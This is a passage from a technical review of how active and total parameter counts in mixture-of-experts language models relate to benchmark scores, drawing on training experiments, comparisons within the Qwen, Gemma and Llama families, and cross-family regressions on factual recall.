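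The losses varied by benchmark. The GSM8K score stayed at 95.4%, but scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, fell by 4.5 and 4.2 points. In another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the largest losses were 5.6 and 4.7 points on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Lv and colleagues allowed answers of up to 38,000 tokens, whereas Chen and Yao turned reasoning off and capped GSM8K answers at 512 tokens. Using fewer active experts may therefore lower scores mainly on harder problems that need long solutions. Some of the drop could come from imperfect retraining, since Qwen3-30B-A3B also lost 4.6 points on an instruction-following test.

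The average number of active experts doesn't determine the score either. In their main method, Lv and colleagues added dummy experts that output zero, so the router could use fewer real experts on some tokens than on others. The model still skipped about half its expert computation, but it averaged 74.2, compared with 73.0 when every token used exactly 4 experts.

### One model trained at four active sizes

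Kundu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stepped MoE*, trained one model from the start to run at several sizes. The model, developed at Apple for devices with little memory, has 12 billion total parameters and can run with 1, 2, 3 or 4 billion of them active. Its first 12 layers are dense and always run. They select the experts for all 44 other layers at once, and those experts stay fixed for 32 tokens so that the device doesn't have to keep loading new ones. Kundu and colleagues also trained dense models on the same dataset.

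| Active parameters | Stepped MoE, GSM8K | Stepped MoE, MMLU | Dense, GSM8K | Dense, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.3% | 57.1% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| 2 billion | 45.9% | 61.4% | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% | 62.3% | 34.5% | 57.8% |
| 4 billion | 48.3% | 63.2% | 41.1% | 61.0% |

The MoE model's benchmark gains shrink quickly as its active parameters increase. Going from 1 to 2 billion active parameters adds 17.6 points on GSM8K, while going from 2 to 4 billion adds only 2.4. On MMLU, the same two doublings add 4.4 and 1.7 points.

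In the dense models, the same doublings add 8.6 and then 15.1 points on GSM8K, so scores on the benchmark still had room to improve. The MoE model's gains may shrink partly because its total parameter count stays at 12 billion, whereas a dense model's total grows with its active count.

The model's design could also be responsible, since all four sizes share the same attention and dense layers, and Kundu and colleagues warn that this may hold back the larger ones. Training data matters too. In the main run, the model saw every sequence four times, once at each size. When Kundu and colleagues used more new text instead, the second doubling added 6.0 points on GSM8K rather than 2.4, though it still added only 1.5 on MMLU.

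The first version trained at several sizes scored 40.5% on GSM8K with 3 billion active parameters, compared with 46.0% for a model trained only at that size. Repeating each sequence, giving larger sizes more weight in training and adding a signal indicating the chosen size raised the score to 48.0%. But because of the repetition, training took about as much compute as training the sizes separately.

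The extra training helped the smallest size most, which makes the effect of active parameters look smaller in the flexible model. Its GSM8K score rises by 19.7 points from 1 to 3 billion active parameters, compared with 27.4 points between models trained separately at those sizes.

Kundu and colleagues also raised total parameters from 12 to 20 billion while keeping 3 billion active. In models trained only at that active size, GSM8K rose from 46.0% to 50.8% and MMLU from 62.1% to 63.4%, while HumanEval fell slightly from 26.4% to 26.0%. In the flexible model, the larger total added 2.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 0.3 points from raising active parameters from 3 to 4 billion.

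The GSM8K gain from extra stored parameters is consistent with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that reasoning performance peaks at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. Kundu and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens. Even for their 20-billion-parameter model, that is 50 tokens per parameter, which is above the peak, so adding experts should still have helped.

The exact slopes may not apply to MoE models with ordinary token-by-token routing. Kundu and colleagues trained one with the same 12 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and it scored 52.8% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MMLU.

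### Tasks that combine several skills

If active parameters matter most for computation, harder combinations of steps should need more active experts. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with puzzles in which a model completes a three-by-three grid by working out several rules at once. The researchers trained a separate small transformer for each value of top-k, with 8 experts per layer, and tested the models on combinations of rules absent from training.

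Models that selected one expert did worst at every difficulty. Those that selected two did about as well as those with more on easy puzzles, but worse on hard ones. For puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of experts was roughly the number of rules. Every model was tested at the top-k it had trained with, so a mismatch between the two doesn't explain these differences. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more active experts also used more training compute.

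Zhao, Wang and colleagues offer a theory for this pattern that, like Zoubeirou a Mayaki's analysis, balances approximation error against estimation error. The approximation error is proportional to N²/k, where N is the number of basic tasks and k the number of selected experts, so a larger N favors a larger k. But they assume this formula instead of deriving it from how a transformer works.

They also changed top-k in two finished models, Mixtral-8x7B and DBRX, on Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which models write a short text that combines several language skills. With its usual 2 of 8 experts, Mixtral's full-mark rate was 1.0 on one or two skills and 0 on four. With 4 or 5 experts, the rate rose to 0.2 on four skills but fell to 0.2 on one.

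These results are much weaker evidence than those from the puzzles. The full-mark rates move in steps of 0.2, which suggests about five texts per setting, so the improvement on four skills may come from a single text. Mixtral's published results for 3 and 8 experts are also identical in every score and margin of error, probably because of a copying mistake. DBRX, which normally selects 4 of 16 experts, earned no full marks on four skills at any setting except 14 experts, where its rate was again 0.2.

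## Comparisons within released model families

Developers train released models on trillions of tokens, so comparing the members of one family tests the claim at the scale people use. These comparisons are less controlled, because developers usually change both active and total parameters between models and seldom publish enough to show that every model received the same training. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an overview of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed, so comparing models within that family requires assuming that these were similar.

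### Choosing comparable models

Jin and colleagues tested 42 models, including five dense and three MoE Qwen3.5 models, on KINA, the knowledge benchmark they published in June 2026. KINA has 899 questions across 261 disciplines. Each question contains several statements, and its ten options are different combinations of them, so random guessing scores 10%. Because a model has to judge the statements together, KINA tests some reasoning as well as recall.

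A comparison that isolates the effect of size should use models from one generation, run in the same thinking mode (with or without written reasoning before the answer). On KINA, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 24.28%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a later version with the same parameter counts that always reasons first, scores 27.03%. The dense Qwen3 models gain 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so this 2.75-point difference equals the gain from making one of them 2.3 times larger.

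Each model should also have the same answer budget. Jin and colleagues let each model write up to 32,000 tokens, with a reasoning budget of 16,000, and averaged four runs. Qwen's sample code for Qwen3.5-27B allows 81,920 tokens, so the lower limit may have cut some answers short and may have affected some models more than others. Jin and colleagues also ran the two smaller Qwen3.5 MoE models, but not the largest, in an 8-bit format. If that format lowered the smaller models' scores, it exaggerates the gain from the middle model to the largest.

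Both the active and total parameter counts need recording, and Raschka advises checking whether the active count includes shared experts, embeddings and the output layer. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for the whole family, lists 3.8 billion active parameters for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but the components in the company's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) add up to only about 3.5 billion.

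### Gains on the two axes

The dense models come first, because their size is unambiguous:

| Dense model | KINA score | Points per decade since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16.66% | |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.52% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.50% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.09% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.35% | 19.4 |

A straight line fitted to these five scores is

score = 17.57 + 14.81 · log₁₀(size in billions)

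This reproduces the slope of 14.8 points per decade that Jin and colleagues report. With only five models, the standard error is 1.5 and the 95% interval is about 10 to 20.

Jin and colleagues do not give slopes for the MoE models, but their scores of 35.43%, 38.88% and 42.99% are enough to calculate them:

| Step | Gain in points | Per decade of total parameters | Per decade of active parameters |
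|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B to 122B-A10B | 3.45 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 122B-A10B to 397B-A17B | 4.11 | 8.0 | 17.8 |

Scores rise slightly more steeply over the last increase in model size than over the one before it when plotted against total parameters, and much more steeply when plotted against active parameters, which Jin and colleagues use in their own plot of MoE models. These slopes do not show the "mild log-linear saturation" and possible diminishing returns to size that Jin and colleagues infer from the scores of the two largest models.

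The apparent acceleration is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues warn that gaps below about 2 points are too small to resolve. If each gain could be off by 2 points, the slope per tenfold increase in total parameters could be anywhere from 2.7 to 10.1 for the first step and from 4.1 to 11.9 for the last. For active parameters, the ranges are 2.8 to 10.4 and 9.2 to 26.5. Even the 2-point margin may be too narrow, because a score near 40% on 899 questions has a sampling error of up to 1.6 points, although testing every model on the same questions removes part of it. The slope between neighboring dense models also varies widely, from 4.5 to 26.5, even though their active and total counts are the same.

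A better argument for a slowdown compares the MoE models with the line fitted to the dense models. If MoE scores rose as steeply as dense ones, the largest MoE model would outscore the smallest by 11.2 points if only active parameters mattered, or by 15.6 if only total parameters did. The actual difference is 7.6 points. But with a dense slope of 10, the bottom of its 95% interval, the expected difference from active parameters alone would be about 7.5 points. The shortfall might come from chance variation in the five dense scores, or the smallest MoE model might be unusually good for its size.

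### Dense-equivalent sizes and the square-root rule

The dense line also converts each MoE score into a dense-equivalent size. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, (35.43 − 17.57) / 14.81 is 1.206, and 10^1.206 is about 16, so the dense-equivalent size is about 16 billion parameters. The same method works for the original Qwen3 models, whose six dense scores give a slope of 7.56.

Many people estimate this size with a simpler formula, the square root of total × active parameters, which is a weighted geometric mean with a weight of 0.5 on the total. This rule of thumb has no clear published origin and circulates in online forums and calculators, usually without a derivation.

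| Model | Dense-equivalent size on KINA (billions) | Range of one standard error | Square-root rule | Weight on total implied by KINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 | 12 to 22 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 27 | 19 to 39 | 35 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 52 | 35 to 77 | 82 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11 | 8 to 14 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 52 | 38 to 70 | 72 | 0.36 |

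The dense-equivalent sizes for the largest model in each generation are extrapolations, because the largest dense models have 27 and 32 billion parameters. The ranges are wide because a small error in the score causes a large error in size. One extra point on KINA raises the dense-equivalent size by 17% for a Qwen3.5 model and 36% for a Qwen3 model.

The square-root rule's predictions are within a factor of 1.6 of every estimate, but they are too low for the smallest Qwen3.5 MoE model and too high for the largest MoE model in each generation. None of these misses is much more than one standard error, so the KINA scores can't confirm or refute the rule. In both generations, the implied weight on total parameters falls as the models grow. This trend may not hold up, and it could also mean that the dense line bends above 30 billion parameters, where there are no dense models to check it.

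The training experiments give the rule some support, because the weights they imply for loss range from about 0.4 to 0.65, on either side of 0.5. The rule's weakness is that it uses only the two parameter counts. It ignores training data, although the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a model with 32 experts a larger dense-equivalent size after longer training. It also gives the same dense-equivalent size for trivia and mathematics, although experiments on small models found that stored parameters affect the two differently. The rule is only a reasonable first guess for an average over many tasks.

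### Why three MoE models are not enough

The three Qwen3.5 MoE models cannot show whether scores follow total or active parameters, because the two counts rise almost together (the correlation between their logarithms is 0.98). A line based only on total parameters fits the three KINA scores to within 0.3 points, and a line based only on active parameters fits them to within 1.1 points. Both errors are smaller than the 2-point difference that KINA can resolve.

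Using both counts at once does not help, because the formula that combines them has three unknowns, a, b and c, and so fits any three scores exactly. Here b = −3.2 for active parameters and c = 9.5 for total parameters, which would mean that active parameters lower the score. If the middle model had scored one point higher, b and c would both be 4.2, and the two counts would matter equally. That model's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

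With a correlation of 0.98 between active and total parameter counts, the standard errors of b and c are about five times what they would be if the counts varied independently. Using more benchmark questions would reduce the noise, but choosing pairs of models in which the two counts do not rise together is far more effective.

### Equal active counts: Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 family contains such a pair. According to Meta, Llama 4 Scout has 16 experts and Llama 4 Maverick has 128, and both use 17 billion parameters on each token. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists totals of 109 billion and 400 billion. If scores followed active parameters alone, the two models should score about the same. Meta's *Llama 4* page gives these results:

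| Benchmark | Scout | Maverick | Gain per decade of total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | 74.3% | 80.5% | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 57.2% | 69.8% | 22 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 32.8% | 43.4% | 19 |

The page labels the science scores as DocVQA, but they appear to be GPQA Diamond results. DocVQA is a document-reading test, and the page lists different scores for it elsewhere.

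Maverick beats Scout on all three tests, and its gains are larger in science reasoning and programming than in the test closest to recall. This counts against the idea that stored parameters help only with facts. It is compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that reasoning in small models improves with more experts until training falls to about 20 tokens per total parameter, then declines. Scout and Maverick are both above that level. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, or 367 and 55 tokens per total parameter.

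The difference in training tokens should have favored Scout. Because the active counts are equal, Maverick used only about 55% as much pretraining compute as Scout. Other differences could have favored Maverick. Meta trained a much larger model, Behemoth, as a teacher for the new models, and Maverick may have learned more from it than Scout did, which would account for part of the gap. Meta also built Scout to accept up to 10 million tokens of input, which may have changed what it trained on. The pair is good evidence that active parameters do not fully explain benchmark scores, but the points per decade in the table do not isolate the extra experts' contribution.

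### Similar totals: Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4

Two other pairs have similar total parameter counts but very different active counts. Qwen3.5-27B is dense and uses nine times as many parameters per token as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although its total is smaller. Google's dense Gemma 4 31B has 30.7 billion parameters, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion and uses 3.8 billion per token.

The Qwen3.5 pair is more informative because the MoE model has 30% more total parameters than the dense model. Neither the total nor the active parameter count alone predicts the MoE model's KINA score of 35.4%. If only total parameters mattered, it should score slightly higher than the dense model, but it scores 3.9 points lower. If only active parameters mattered, it should score 24.6%, the dense line's value for a model with 3 billion parameters.

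The dense model's lead on KINA also varies by subject. It is 7.1 points in science, which has about 200 questions, and 2.4 in engineering, which has about 300. It is less than a point in medicine and in law, but each has fewer than 100 questions.

When it launched a newer model in April 2026, Alibaba Cloud published scores for both pairs in one table. These are the average leads of the dense models, in percentage points:

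| Category | Qwen3.5-27B over 35B-A3B | Gemma 4 31B over 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (4 benchmarks) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics and science reasoning (7) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Coding agents (9) | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Other agent tasks (7) | 5.3 | 5.7 |

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The coding-agent average leaves out one test that Alibaba Cloud reports as a rating instead of a percentage.

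The dense models lead in every category, and by most on coding and agent tasks. This is consistent with active parameters mattering more for long computations than for recall. Some of the low scores seem to have other causes, though. Gemma 4 26B-A4B solves 17.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the 31B model solves 52.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the two are 2.9 points apart. Alibaba Cloud ran SWE-bench with its own software for connecting models to tools, and the smaller Gemma model may have handled that software badly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 4.4% on SkillsBench, another agent test, but its successor scores 28.7% with the same parameter counts.

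The dense models also differ from their MoE counterparts in shape. For example, Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, while the 26B-A4B model has 30. Some of the dense model's advantage may come from its greater depth, which also increases its active parameter count. If both models in a pair were trained on the same number of tokens, the dense one used eight or nine times as much training compute, so its lead does not show that its design is more efficient.

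### Dense-equivalent size by task

Leads in percentage points are hard to compare between benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, another test of academic knowledge, both Qwen3.5 models score about 93%, so even a large difference in ability could produce only a small gap. Dense-equivalent size reduces this problem because it compares the MoE model with smaller and larger dense models on the same test.

For Qwen3.5, scores for the 27B and 35B-A3B models come from Qwen's model card. The 9B and 4B scores come from Qwen's card for the smaller models, and a copy of it published by Mirai shows the mathematics and coding results. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind reports every size in thinking mode. Interpolating between the nearest dense models on a logarithmic axis gives these sizes, in billions of parameters:

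| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 21 | 23 |
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge | 19 | |
| GPQA Diamond | Science reasoning | 19 | 22 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Mathematics | 19 | |
| AIME 2026 | Mathematics | | 29 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Coding | 17 | 22 |
| OJBench | Coding | 18 | |
| Codeforces rating | Coding | | 13 |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 5 | |
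| MRCR v2 | Long documents | | 12 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Agent tasks | | 8 |

The square-root rule gives both models a dense-equivalent size of about 10 billion parameters. On knowledge, science, mathematics and most coding tests, their dense-equivalent sizes are much larger, and closer to the total parameter count than to the active count. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the implied weights on the total are between 0.7 and 0.8 on these tests.

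The differences among those skills are too small to support a ranking. One more point on MMLU-Pro would raise the Qwen model's dense-equivalent size by more than a third. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the Gemma model's dense-equivalent size is 29 billion parameters, which is more than the 25.2 billion it stores, probably by chance.

Two of the lowest values come from long-context tests. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 58.5%, below the dense 9B model's 63.0%. On MRCR v2, where a model has to find particular passages in a very long conversation, Gemma 4 26B-A4B scores only slightly higher than the dense 12B model. These results resemble the weakness in reading comprehension that Abnar and colleagues found in small sparse models. The pattern does not hold on every long-document test, since the Qwen model's value on LongBench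 v2 is 19 billion parameters.

Gemma's results on agent tasks are also uneven. The MoE model scores lower than the dense 12B model on Terminal Bench Hard (14% vs. 18%) and on customer-service tasks for a telecom company (43.0% vs. 54.4%), but higher on similar tasks for a retailer (85.5% vs. 77.6%).

The Gemma figures depend heavily on that 12B model, which differs from the 31B in more than size. Google DeepMind built it without the separate image-processing components that the other models use, and also trained it on audio. If these differences lowered its text scores, the MoE model's dense-equivalent sizes are too high.

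### A pair in which the two counts disagree

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 4.5 times as many total parameters as the dense 27B model but only 37% as many active ones. If scores depended only on active parameters, the dense model would win on every task, and if they depended only on total parameters, the MoE model would. The two should tie if the weight on the total is 0.40, so a clear win for the MoE model on a given task implies a higher weight, and a clear loss implies a lower one.

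The two models are nearly tied on KINA, at 38.88% and 39.35%. Across the 37 language benchmarks in Qwen's table, the MoE model leads on 23, the dense model on 13, and they tie on one. Human raters also slightly prefer the MoE model on Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists Arena ratings of 1416 for the MoE model and 1404 for the dense one.

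| Benchmark | 122B-A10B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| MMLU-Redux, knowledge | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| SuperGPQA, knowledge | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| C-Eval, knowledge | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| HMMT, February 2025, mathematics | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, coding | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| Terminal Bench 2, coding agents | 49.4% | 41.6% |

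The MoE model leads on all four knowledge tests, which fits the idea that total parameters matter most for facts. The dense model leads on several coding and mathematics tests, but by small margins. On Terminal Bench 2, the MoE model leads by 7.8 points despite using fewer parameters per token. Scores on agent tasks therefore don't consistently rise with active parameters, although the pairs with similar total parameters suggested they might.

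### How a new generation misleads

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement of April 2026 invites a tempting comparison. The new dense model beats the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding benchmark in the announcement, with a fifteenth of its total parameters. Because it has more active parameters, 27 billion against 17 billion, this could pass for strong evidence that the active count decides coding scores. Adding the older dense model of the same size shows what is wrong with that reading:

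| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| SkillsBench | 27.2% | 30.0% | 48.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.5% | 88.4% | 87.8% |

Qwen's model card for Qwen3.6-27B lists the same number of layers and feed-forward width as the older 27B model. Neither the active nor the total parameter count changed, yet the Terminal-Bench score rose by 17.7 points and the SkillsBench score by 21.0. Within the older generation, the MoE model leads the dense one on four of the five tests and is nearly tied with it on SWE-bench Pro, so the newer dense model's lead over the MoE model comes from newer training.

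The newer training raised the Terminal-Bench score from 40.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 51.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the MMLU-Pro score slipped from 85.3% to 85.2%. Comparing sizes across generations would therefore distort the apparent effect of size much more on agent tasks than on knowledge tests. Scores also depend on the testing method. Qwen3.5-27B scores 72.4% on SWE-bench Verified in Qwen's original table and 75.0% in Alibaba Cloud's later one.

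### Families released since

Qwen3.6 adds another pair with similar total parameters. The dense 27B model leads the 35B-A3B model by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.8 on GPQA Diamond, so the older pair's result holds up after a change in training. The KINA analysis can't be repeated with Qwen3.6 because it needs several MoE sizes. The 122B and 397B versions were apparently unavailable in the months after Qwen3.6's release, since users on Hugging Face were asking Qwen for them.

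DeepSeek V4 has two MoE models that differ in both total and active parameters, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. V4 Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total, 5.6 times as many, and 49 billion active, 3.8 times as many. In the June 2026 Arena ratings that Google DeepMind reproduces, V4 Pro's thinking mode is 22 points ahead of V4 Flash's. In the same ratings, GLM 5.1 is 18 points ahead of GLM 5, almost as large a gap, although the update left both counts unchanged at 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active.

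## Regressions across many model families

A single family rarely has more than a handful of models, so some researchers pool models from many developers. This gives them dozens of models, and total and active parameters are less closely correlated than within one family. But researchers lose control over training, because developers use different data and methods. If these differences happen to vary with size, a regression can misattribute their effects to size.

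### Obscure facts in 93 open models

The largest such comparison is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Bojie Li of Pine AI tested how well models recall facts they cannot work out by reasoning. One question asks who composed the Enigma Variations, and a much harder one asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The Wikidata database supplied 557 of them, and another 345 ask about individual computer scientists. A language model wrote most of the rest. Li later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong reference answers.

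A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. To relate scores to size, Li fitted lines to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

| Models | Size measured by | Line's value at 1 billion | Points per decade | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 | Total parameters | 24.2% | 15.9 | 0.91 |
| 52 dense | Total parameters | 24.5% | 15.1 | 0.88 |
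| 41 MoE | Total parameters | 28.2% | 14.5 | 0.67 |
| 41 MoE | Active parameters | 45.3% | 14.4 | 0.41 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a line accounts for. It is 1 if every score lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average score. Among the MoE models, total parameters account for two-thirds of the variation and active parameters for about two-fifths. R² also depends on the range of model sizes. It is higher for all 93 models than for either group alone, partly because the full set includes both tiny dense models and huge MoE ones.

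The slopes for dense and MoE models are nearly equal, but this doesn't favor either count, because the MoE slope is about the same whether scores are plotted against active or total parameters. The heights of the lines are more informative. At 10 billion active parameters, the MoE line is at 59.7%, while the dense line is at 39.6% for a model of 10 billion parameters. A dense model would have to be about 20 times larger to close that gap. At 100 billion total parameters, the lines are only 2.5 points apart, at 57.2% for MoE models and 54.7% for dense ones.

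The slight lead of MoE models over dense models with the same total parameter count is unexpected, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that MoE models have slightly less storage capacity than dense ones. Differences in training between the two groups are a likely cause of the lead.

### Estimating both effects at once

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fits each count separately, so it doesn't estimate b and c, the separate effects of active and total parameters. The published slopes and R² values, together with the correlation between the two counts, are enough for a rough estimate. For the MoE models in Li's results, the correlation between the logarithms of the counts is about 0.86, based on the active counts that developers publish.

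| Effect of a tenfold increase | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (c) | 18 | 12 to 25 |
| Active parameters (b) | −5 | −13 to 3 |

Adding active parameters to the regression raises R² only from 0.67 to 0.68. The estimate for b is negative, but its interval includes zero, so it is not evidence that active parameters harm recall. The estimate would also be positive if the correlation were below 0.79. The true intervals are wider, because some of the 41 entries are the same network tested with and without written reasoning.

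Pooling model families helps separate the effects of active and total parameter counts. With a correlation of 0.86 between the two counts, the standard errors of b and c are about twice what they would be if the counts varied independently, compared with five times in the Qwen3.5 family.

### The threefold interval

Li also used the line for all 93 models in reverse, to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. To test this, he left out one open model at a time, refitted the line and predicted that model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% prediction interval spans a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a model that scores like a typical 100-billion-parameter model could plausibly have anywhere from about 31 to 320 billion parameters.

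A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to about 8 points of score, and post-training can move a score by more than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 77.3% with written reasoning and 60.1% without it, which correspond to sizes of 2.2 trillion and 181 billion parameters on the fitted line. A typical MoE model has at least ten times as many total parameters as active ones, so a single score can indicate which count is closer to the size on the line, but not whether the weight on the total is 0.7 or 1.

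An early version of Li's work subtracted points for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that its code did not treat negative tier scores as the text described. With that penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion parameters if negative tier scores are raised to zero and 1.5 trillion if they are left alone. Li's July 2026 revision removes the problem by dropping the penalty. It tests how other penalties affect the fit for all 93 models, but doesn't repeat the comparison of total and active parameters under those penalties.

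### Recall per parameter over time

Newer models often match older ones that were much larger. Under the proposed Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. If this held for factual recall, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

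This is strong evidence against the Densing Law for obscure facts, but it doesn't rule out slower progress. At the top of the interval, scores would rise by 4 points a year, the same gain as making a model 1.8 times larger. Individual families also differ from the average. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 54.8%, about the same as Qwen3-235B-A22B from the previous generation, which has almost seven times as many total parameters.

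Reasoning benchmarks behave differently. Using scores published by developers, Li fitted total size and release date together:

| Benchmark | Models | R² for total size alone | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic knowledge | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
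| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

On GPQA Diamond, a release date one year later is associated with a score about 24 points higher, so a regression on size that omits the date could be badly misleading. If newer MoE models are also sparser, gains from better training would appear as an effect of total parameters. Li did not fit these benchmarks against active parameters.

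### How the choice of questions may favor total parameters

Li assigned questions to tiers by testing them on six models, in order of total size. A question went into the tier of the first model that answered it correctly. If a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous, which removed about 15% of candidates. The order would be different by active parameters:

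| Model used to set the tiers | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The fourth model has more total parameters than the third but fewer active ones. The filter removed questions that the third model got right and the fourth got wrong, but kept questions with the opposite result. This favors total parameters by construction, though the size of the effect is unknown. Leaving one model at a time out of the regression doesn't test for this bias, because the questions stay the same.

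Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. None of the models below helped to set the tiers:

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 61.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 47.0% |
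| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 | 4 | 45.2% |

In all three families, the model with more total parameters recalls more, even when it has far fewer active ones. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beats the dense 27B model by 3.0 points here but trails it on KINA, which also tests some reasoning. The 122B model leads the dense one by 9.5 points here but is nearly tied with it on KINA. Size may not explain all of the Llama gap, since Li suspects that Scout refuses many questions it could answer.

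These pairs make it unlikely that the filter alone produced the result. A cleaner test would be to choose the questions without trying them on any MoE model, then repeat the comparison.

### Telling true statements from false ones

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, published in October 2026 by Yuchen Wu and Jerry Wei, measures something between stored knowledge and its use. The probes separate true statements from false ones, which come in pairs that differ only in the answer, for example that a man served in the United States Army and that he served in the Marine Corps. A probe's error is 1 minus the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

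Within a dense family, error falls as a power of model size. Besides Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one other MoE model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, belongs to a dense family whose trend gives an expected error at each count:

| Model | Measured error | Expected at total size | Expected at active size | Dense-equivalent size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 | 15 |

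The Gemma model's error, like the Qwen model's, lies between the two predictions and is closer to the one for total size. The implied weight on total size is about 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the Qwen model.

The Gemma result is more reliable than the Qwen result because Gemma's dense family extends to 31 billion parameters. The Qwen trend is based on models of at most 9 billion and may predict too low an error at 35 billion. It predicts an error of 0.032 for the finished Qwen3.5-27B, which has an error of 0.036. If dense models of 35 billion parameters would have an error above 0.028, the MoE model performs closer to a dense model of its total size than the table suggests.

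Three other MoE models have no comparable dense family, and their errors show why pooling them would be risky. Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B has an error of 0.092, Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B 0.070 and Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B 0.058. All three have about 3 billion active parameters, but Kimi-Linear has the most total parameters and the largest error.

### Four models on multi-hop reasoning

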